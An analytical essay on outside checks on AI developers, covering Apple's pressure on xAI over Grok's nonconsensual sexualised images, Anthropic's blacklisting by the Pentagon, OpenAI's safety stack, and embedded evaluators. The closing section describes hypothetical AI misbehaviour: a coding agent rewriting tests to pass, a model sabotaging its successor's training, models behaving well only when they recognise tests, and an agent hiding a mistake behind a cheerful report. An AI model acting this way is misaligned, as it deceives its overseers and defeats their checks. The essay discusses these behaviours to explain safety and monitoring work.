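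Apple's parental-control tools now include an interface that lets an app export data on how people use their phones. A developer in Apple's *Device Activity* forum describes it as specific to the EU. The 2021 tools did not allow this export, so wider access has meant less privacy, though only for people who agree to it. In *iOS 26.4*, a post on the same forum, a developer complains that once an app asks for the new access, people can no longer let it block apps without also letting it see their usage.

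Another developer found that Screen Time stops recording usage while a competing app has the data, because Apple allows only one app to have it at a time. A parent who wants to try a competitor therefore has to give up Apple's reports. Limiting how many companies hold a child's data makes sense, but Screen Time keeps the data within the family, so turning it off protects nobody. There may be a technical reason for the limit, and if so, Apple should be able to state it.

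### Whether security has suffered

MacRumors' *Apple Challenges EU Digital Markets Act Over Feature Delays* (2025) reports Apple's claims that other app stores expose Europeans to malware and have brought pornography and gambling apps to the iPhone. Apple also said it had held back features, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, because it couldn't open them to competitors' devices without exposing users' data.

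Exposure to malware means a higher risk, but Apple would need to show how many phones were infected to establish actual harm. Pornography may be a good reason for a parent to avoid an app store, but it isn't a security failure. Customers do lose out when features are missing, but Apple decides whether to withhold them, and each delay helps its campaign against the law.

A fair test would compare infections among people who use other stores with infections among similar people who don't. Totals for the whole of Europe could hide a serious problem. If 1% of iPhone owners used another store and caught malware ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would be

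0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

times what it was before, a 9% rise that could easily pass for ordinary variation. Apple checks the apps from every store and can see which ones it later has to disable, so it is in a good position to publish much of this comparison. Until it or someone else does, Apple's warnings are a reason to monitor the other stores closely but weak evidence that the law has made iPhones less safe.

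### Outside safeguards for AI models

A model developer has less power over independent vendors than Apple had over app makers in 2019. A guard that reads only text needs no permission from the developer, because the deployer's own software has the text. A vendor turned away by one developer can still sell to customers of other models. The developer's terms matter when a vendor wants something only the developer can supply, such as signals from a probe or permission to build on the most capable models, which Anthropic already restricts.

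Suppose a developer let vendors connect their guards to its servers but barred them from keeping any customer's prompts for more than a day. The privacy reason would be genuine, but vendors couldn't search older prompts for attacks they had missed or detect an attack spread over two weeks. The developer could do both if it kept the same prompts for 30 days. Kaspersky made a similar complaint about analytics. The developer could remove this advantage by applying the same time limit to everyone, including itself, or by letting vendors search the stored prompts on its servers.

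A developer could use an approach like Apple's tokens to share a model's internal signals. It could offer a list of probes, each with a label such as "weapons" or "self-harm", and a hospital's vendor could write a rule that sends a conversation to a nurse whenever the self-harm probe responds. The developer's servers would apply the rule, and the vendor would never receive the activations or the exact score. The vendor would be limited to the probes on the list, much as parental-control companies are limited to the tools Apple provides. But a developer that used such probes in its own products couldn't justify denying vendors even this limited access by saying that activations are too sensitive to share.

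## Grok and the app stores: an outside check on a developer's weak safeguards

In January 2026 Apple used its control of the App Store against a model developer whose safeguards had failed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok and at the time also owned the social network X. People could use Grok inside X, in its own app or on its website. Late in 2025, X users discovered that Grok would alter photos of real people, including children, to show them nearly undressed or in sexual poses without their consent. Grok published the altered photos on X.

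### The images and xAI's response

Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to put people in bikinis or lingerie, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But a letter from three US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, described other Grok images that showed women being sexually abused, tortured and killed, Smalley reports in *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*.

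Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period in late December, according to an analysis that Bloomberg reported. The Decoder cites an estimate by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 1.8 million in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. "Sexualised" can mean anything from a bikini to a scene of abuse, so these figures indicate the general scale better than the number of illegal images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

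On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Wyden said this would only "make some of its users pay for the privilege of producing horrific images". People could also still make the images in the separate Grok app, according to PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*.

About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. X also said it would block newly generated images of that kind in countries where they are illegal. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had just opened.

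A paywall may deter people who don't want their name on a payment record, but it doesn't restrict what they can ask for. The limits xAI announced within a week of the paywall at least applied to the requests themselves. Since they followed so quickly, they probably hadn't been delayed by a lack of technology.

### Who could intervene

The people in the photos could do little. Ofcom (2026) advised anyone worried about an image to report it to the platform or contact a helpline, and to tell the Internet Watch Foundation if the image might show child abuse. These steps may get an image taken down, but they don't stop Grok from making another. Companies and governments had more power, though each could affect only part of the service.

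| Outside party | What it could reach | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | The X and Grok apps on iPhones | Rejected updates and privately threatened removal |
| Google | The X and Grok apps in its Play Store | Had announced no action by April |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Access to Grok within their borders | Blocked it |
| Ofcom | X, but not illegal images made in the standalone Grok service | Opened an investigation on 12 January |
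| European Commission | X, including the Grok features built into it | Opened an investigation on 26 January |

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. When a chatbot makes an image for one person without searching the web, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then it requires only age checks. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading illegal images but not the standalone Grok service for creating them. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the European Commission similarly had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok and had to act through Grok's connection to X.

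Apple's rules applied to both apps and banned "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, as quoted in The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The rules gave Apple enough discretion to act without first deciding which images were illegal in which country, though makers of parental-control apps had good reason to dislike Apple having so much discretion.

### Apple's private threat

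On 9 January the three senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps. They argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, made in court and elsewhere, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Five days later 28 organisations wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), said Grok was being used to violate Google Play's content policy.

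The senators asked for written answers by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. Apple replied on 30 January but made no public comment at the time. The reply became known only in April, when NBC News obtained a copy.

9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter at length. After complaints and news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok violated its guidelines and told their developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. It rejected a first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". It then reviewed new versions and found that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. After further changes, it found that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

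It is hard to say how much credit Apple deserves for xAI's restrictions. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the "instigator of the changes". But a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* says X moved beyond the paywall under pressure from European regulators. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, before the paywall. None of the three news accounts of Apple's letter dates the rejections, so they don't show whether Apple or regulators applied pressure first.

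Apple's influence is clearer in the later changes to the Grok app. By then Apple had accepted X's fixes but still wanted more from Grok, and it approved the app only after xAI made further changes. Other pressure may have helped, but xAI had twice submitted weaker versions before that.

### What happened afterwards

Sexualised images became much less common but did not disappear. In April NBC News reported dozens of cases from the previous month in which Grok had sexualised people without their consent. Some users had got around the limits by asking Grok to show people in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. These are only the cases that reporters documented, so comparing them with the earlier rate of thousands an hour doesn't show how far the total fell.

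X responded that it strictly prohibits such images and that xAI has extensive safeguards, including prompt filters, continuous monitoring and frequent model updates. But Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Google's part is still unclear. It did not answer Smalley's request for comment in January, and when Apple's letter came out in April, neither Google nor the senators had shared any reply from Google, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Google may still have acted privately, since Apple had also seemed inactive until someone gave its letter to a journalist.

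### Distribution control as a safeguard

Apple got results in weeks without a court order or access to xAI's model. It didn't need to design a safeguard, because it could reject an update and leave xAI to work out a better one. Indonesia and Malaysia also acted quickly by blocking Grok, but that cut off people who used it for harmless things. Apple's threat pressured xAI to fix the service while keeping it available.

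The threat worked mainly because xAI would have lost customers if the app were removed. When Apple removes an app, people can no longer download it, but existing copies usually keep working, and iPhone owners could still have used Grok's website. If 40% of Grok's image requests had come from the iPhone app, removing it could have stopped at most that share, and less if people switched to the website. A fix on xAI's servers could also protect website users, but Apple had no authority to require that.

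Such a threat has little force against a service that doesn't need an app store. In December, Mantzarlis found that most of the biggest "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photos, were still open to users in at least two EU countries (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). App review doesn't keep all such tools out of the stores either. In April 2026, Senator Ossoff's office cited reports that both stores had hosted dozens of them (*Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026).

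App review also suits ordinary software better than AI models. Apple reviews one version of an app, but Grok's image generator and many of its safeguards run on xAI's servers, so xAI can loosen them after approval without submitting a new version. A store would have to keep testing the service. Even if Grok refused all of a tester's 1,000 varied attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would let through about 600 images a day at January's volume of around 200,000.

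Apple's secrecy made its check harder to trust. "Substantially improved" could mean that Grok refused 99% of bad requests or only 70%. If Apple had published its test, Google could have used it too, and researchers could have repeated it in April to see whether Grok had got worse. Discretion may have helped, since a company can sometimes back down more easily in private, but Apple could have published its findings once it had approved the app.

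Apple also had business interests in the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk planned to sue Apple for allegedly favouring OpenAI in its App Store rankings, so removing Grok might have helped his case. Apple usually takes a commission on subscriptions bought inside apps, which gave it another reason to keep Grok, especially once only subscribers could use the image tools. Customers had no way to check whether these interests affected Apple's decision, though the interests alone don't show that it chose wrongly.

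Apple's treatment of other apps raises the same doubt. The parental-control company OurPact said it had no warning before Apple removed its app, whereas Grok stayed in the store through two rejections. Senator Wyden's office, in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, contrasts the companies' inaction over Grok with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the US government. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a suspicion that the stores treat apps from rich companies with many users more leniently. Giving xAI time to fix Grok was defensible, but small developers should get the same chance.

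Competition law could weaken this kind of check. If xAI had offered Grok through another app store in the EU, Apple would have reviewed it more narrowly. Apple couldn't have rejected the app for its subject matter and would have had much less leverage. Europeans would then have depended more on regulators, who have moved more slowly.

### Why a vendor's filter would not have helped

Grok had no separate deployer like the insurer, which might buy a guard to protect its own business. xAI trained the model, ran it on its own servers, built it into X and published the output there. Only xAI could have installed an independent vendor's filter for sexualised images, however good the filter was.

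Suppose the filter caught 95% of these requests. At 200,000 images a day, it would have stopped 190,000, but only if xAI had used it. Another company that built a product on Grok could have added the filter to its own service, but that wouldn't have changed Grok on X. The people in the photos couldn't apply a filter to strangers' requests, and they weren't the ones paying xAI, though some of the people making the images were.

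xAI seems to have put little effort into safeguards before the scandal. Vergnolle cites reports that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month used the chatbot by the end of the year. That is one safety worker for every 28 to 42 million users. A small team can still buy or build automated filters, so the ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. But Vergnolle also points to the "spicy mode" that xAI advertised for its image and video tool, and argues that the company removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

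A vendor can help a developer that lacks expertise, but a developer that doesn't want a safeguard won't buy one. In that case, someone else has to be able to penalize the developer, as Apple did.

### The regulators' investigations

No regulator in Britain or the EU had fined X over the Grok images by the start of December 2026. The European Commission said in January that the risks "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and an official said X's fixes had not convinced the Commission. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The Commission could impose temporary measures before it finishes, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 was for other matters, such as advertising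 transparency.

The Digital Services Act, which the Commission is enforcing here, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Self-assessment is a weak check when a company can leave out its riskiest product.

Ofcom announced in February that its staff would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) lists no findings against X so far. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When Ofcom told X that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography, X fixed the problem at once,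 without a penalty. That problem was not directly related to the Grok reports. Unlike Apple, Ofcom published what it found and what X did.

Regulators are slower partly because they have to gather evidence and let the company respond. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, but Griffiths (2026) concedes in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that this isn't "particularly speedy". Griffiths suggests a new power to order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases. With it, Ofcom might have been able to publicly require changes to Grok on X in January, but it would still have needed wider jurisdiction to reach the standalone service.

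The EU has since put the duty on the AI system's supplier. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material, so it would seem to apply to a general chatbot like Grok. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as one example of an adequate safeguard. The Commission is also pressing Apple, Google and Meta to explain how they limit the spread of these tools, according to a Courthouse News report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Enforcement will depend on checking whether a supplier's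 safeguards work, and Mantzarlis notes that nobody can verify those of the big nudifier sites.

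## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon: when the customer wants to set the limits

xAI tightened Grok's limits only under outside pressure. Anthropic came under pressure to loosen its own, from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

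### From a usage policy to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the early history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always contained the two prohibitions, which didn't stop the Pentagon from granting Anthropic a Top Secret clearance or, in July 2025, signing an agreement worth up to $200 million.

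That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy in a memo. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the memo required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon AI contract within 180 days. The memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

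Relations worsened over a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

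On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

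### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. On 27 August Lin struck down that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic had shown, with uncontradicted evidence, that it couldn't access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had a copy. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for such criticism violated the First Amendment.

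The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law, from 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read this law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever the motive. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

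Both courts could be right about their own statutes, because the 2018 definition is broader, but they disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. That explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, or why Michael kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur, both of which Lin's account explains better.

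On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

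For now, the 2018 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use it. Even if Anthropic wins, it may not get the military work back. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

### Three ways to limit a customer

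Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored each prompt's risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. A developer that wants more control can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a safety system, such as the classifiers described earlier, on its own servers.

| Kind of limit | Who interprets it | Who can detect a breach | What happens when the parties disagree |
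|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer at first, then perhaps a court | The customer; the developer only if it gets records or someone tells it | The use usually continues while they argue |
| Refusals trained into the model | The developer in advance, through the training | The customer sees refusals; the developer may never learn of requests that got through | The customer rewords the request, asks for a different version or changes model |
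| A safety system the developer runs | The developer, through its rules and thresholds | The developer, if it can see the traffic or the alerts | The system blocks the request until the developer changes it, unless the contract lets the customer overrule it |

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Claude to search location records that the government has bought from a data broker. The contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the analyst's superiors are the first to judge whether this search breaks that rule. Anthropic can't see the prompt, so it might learn about the search from a newspaper months later, if at all.

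The developer would then have few good options. Tillipman says that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can expect money at the end, not an order for the government to stop. Many military AI deals are probably "other transactions", which fall outside the main procurement rules, and the remedies are whatever the parties negotiated. The developer could try to withdraw its model, but Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

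Trained refusals work even on a classified network that the developer can't see. But the model often lacks the context needed to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. For example, a request to identify faces in a crowd may not indicate whether the photo shows enemy soldiers or American protesters. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before approving it, so it could find unwanted refusals and reject the model. Refusals can also interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

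A developer has the most control when the safety system runs on its own servers, because the system can stop a forbidden use as it happens. This also makes the Pentagon's fear more realistic, since a developer that can block a surveillance request can also block a legitimate request during a battle, by mistake or on purpose.

### OpenAI's "safety stack"

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said it would keep full discretion over its "safety stack", the technical controls around them. Tillipman says the models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could update its classifiers and check that nobody crossed its red lines, and that security-cleared staff would be involved. On surveillance and autonomous weapons, the contract mostly refers to existing laws and Pentagon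 policies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". Users boycotted the company, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments, including one that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

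Critics doubted that the terms would prevent the uses Anthropic had refused. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* pointed out that the original agreement restricted collecting private information but didn't explicitly ban collecting Americans' public information in bulk. Anthropic had asked for such a ban, covering location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers, and the Pentagon had refused.

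The government can already buy much of this data legally, but it has lacked the staff to read it all. Suppose an agency has 100 million messages and an analyst can read 500 an hour. Reading them all would take 100 analysts about a year. If a model could read each message for a tenth of a cent, the job would cost $100,000. A law that relied on the shortage of analysts to protect people's privacy would no longer protect it.

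Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a post by anonymous guest authors who consulted a national security lawyer, makes a similar criticism of the terms on weapons. The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. Running models only in the cloud doesn't solve the problem, because an AI system could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot can.

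The amendments address only some of these concerns. Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" may allow surveillance that the Pentagon describes as a by-product of another task. The new sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may let the Pentagon decide what the prohibition means.

OpenAI replied that the contract, the law, the safety stack and its staff would together prevent both uses. It said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't weaken the limits. Astral Codex Ten disputes this because the clause allowing "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify a date. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military can use public information only for authorised national security missions. Altman accepted that the company might one day disagree with the Pentagon about what is legal, and said "If we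 have to take on that fight we will".

OpenAI's most convincing answer is the safety stack, since it could block a forbidden request before anyone argued about the contract. But OpenAI has said too little about it for outsiders to judge. It's unclear whether the block would stand if the stack stopped something lawful. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's memo implies that the Pentagon would expect to get its way. Altman told staff that he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them".

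The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes OpenAI's position less secure. If a supplier can be a risk whenever it might "manipulate" a product to stop it working, a safety system that can block military requests seems to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms did. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Pentagon may never use that power against OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to consider that risk before refusing a request.

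### The government's case

The administration argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by CGTN (2026) that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but neither can replace Amodei. A company's policy may also change when its management changes or when it needs money.

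If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would also need to know which model allowed what in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. If it did, that was a bad idea, because a commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to grant one. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policies.

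Michael also said the Pentagon obeys the law on surveillance and has strict policies on human oversight of weapons. But the executive branch often decides what the law allows before anyone else can object. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the Bush administration, whose lawyers approved the mass collection of Americans' phone records without warrants. The programme later came under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. The argument from democracy is therefore strongest where Congress has debated a use and allowed it, and weaker where no law covers a use because nobody expected a machine to read everyone's messages.

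### Reliability and conscience

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its limits. One was that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. In his emails to Michael, Amodei said Anthropic based its proposals on knowing how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" how the Pentagon runs its operations.

Even a fairly accurate model could be dangerous here. Suppose a drone sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military and the rest civilian, and the model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would flag 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half of its targets would be wrong. A person who checked each target might catch many of those errors, but a fully autonomous weapon would have no such check.

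The Pentagon could test Anthropic's argument that today's models aren't reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, since it has classified data and experienced operators that Anthropic lacks. The argument allows that a future model might be good enough for some of these weapons. Until then, a developer has good reason to refuse to supply a model for a task it expects the model to fail.

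On surveillance, by contrast, Anthropic's larger concern was that AI would make it far more powerful than existing law anticipated, and a more reliable model would make that worse. The company also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. It based its objection mainly on conscience, and Amodei said it could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

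Conscience is a good reason for a company to refuse to take part in something, but not for it to stop the government from going elsewhere. Anthropic largely accepted this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in May that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin likewise said the Pentagon was free to choose its own vendor. If Hegseth had only ended the contract, he would have kept control of military policy without Anthropic having to give up its principles. The conflict arose because he went beyond the contract and tried to punish the company.

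One developer's refusal may not protect many people, though. Altman told his staff that at least one rival, probably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the issue and probably helped bring about OpenAI's amendments, but the Pentagon still found other models.

### Why a contract is a poor place to decide

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that neither side should settle these questions through purchasing agreements. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI doesn't limit what it does with another company's model. The public often can't read the terms, and in OpenAI's case learned of important changes from Altman's posts on X. Some of the limits may be in a separate contract between the developer and a company such as Palantir,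 which builds the model into its own product.

She wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. A law could apply to every supplier and outlast a change of defence secretary, and citizens could see what it allowed. That is better than leaving two executives to settle the matter by email. But Congress may take years to act, and the Pentagon is using these models now. Until a law exists, a contractual limit is worth having even though it's hard to enforce, because it can give the developer grounds to object to a breach and may persuade cautious officials to seek legal advice first.

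The same approach could spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Taken literally, the clause could affect trained refusals and developer-run filters as well as usage policies.

### When the deployer owns the limits

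As a deployer, the Pentagon wants to set its own safeguards, and in some ways it has a better claim than most. It knows whether a suspect is a foreign spy, whether an officer will review the model's answer and what its rules of engagement allow. Much of this is secret, so a developer couldn't take it into account. The Pentagon also answers for the result. If a model wrongly refuses a request and this delays a warning, the Pentagon's own soldiers may die, and Congress will want an explanation from the Secretary.

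The main objection is that some safeguards protect people outside the contract. The insurer in the earlier examples would lose customers if a looser guard let a thief defraud its policyholders. But an American whose location records are in a government database can't take their business elsewhere, and neither can a family living near a military target. They may never learn that a model was involved, particularly if the operation is classified, so they can't easily complain to a court or a member of Congress.

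Deployer ownership therefore works better for some limits than others. The Pentagon has reason to set sensible rules about which staff may use a model or how often it may wrongly refuse them, because it suffers when those rules are bad. It has much less reason to keep a limit that makes its work harder and mainly protects other people. As with Grok, an independent vendor's guard wouldn't help if the Pentagon declined to buy it.

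The Pentagon could keep control of the settings while letting somebody outside the chain of command check how it used them. Claude Gov already scored the risk of prompts without showing the scores to Anthropic. An inspector general, who investigates abuses inside a government department, could review such scores and the prompts behind them without giving a company any power over operations. Inspectors general have found abuses in surveillance programmes before, according to Astral Codex Ten. Such reviews would come too late to stop a wrongful strike, but they could reveal a surveillance programme that its targets could not discover.

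## Outside evaluators, audits and the law

An inspector general could learn from the Pentagon's prompts what officials had asked Claude to do. The prompts would show much less about whether Claude was trying to do it, which is a question of alignment.

### Why alignment is mainly the developer's job

A developer might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. An agent that rewrites the tests gets the same reward as one that repairs the program, so the training may teach it to cheat. A bank that uses the agent could lock its test files, and a vendor could sell the bank a monitor that watches for edits. Both would help, but neither would remove the habit, and the agent might find a way to cheat that nobody was watching for. Removing the habit means changing the rewards or the examples and retraining the model. With a closed model, only the developer can do that.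 People who download an open-weight model can retrain it too, but usually without the original data or rewards.

Outsiders can still test a model, inspect how the company handles it and report what they find. Until recently, many of them tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage while the developer is using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs.

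Models may also recognise tests. If a model misbehaved in 2% of real tasks but recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave about twice in 1,000 tests. A tester would then estimate a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. An evaluator inside the company could instead look at what the model does in real work.

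Apollo makes a good point about timing, though it would gain if developers took its advice. It wants to become an embedded evaluator and promotes its own monitoring product.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was moving away from trying to explain them completely. It would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining the model completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. Such a monitor might catch an agent that writes a cheerful progress report while its activations translate as a plan to hide a mistake.

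The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and it is hard to check because nobody knows independently what the model was "thinking". A vendor can't build this kind of monitor for a closed model, for the same reason it can't build a probe. But an evaluator with enough access could test one, for instance by training a copy of the model to conceal a fact and seeing whether the monitor finds it.

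### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not its rivals followed. Amodei's November essay announcing Anthropic's pause on releases listed embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing, among five principles for legislation.

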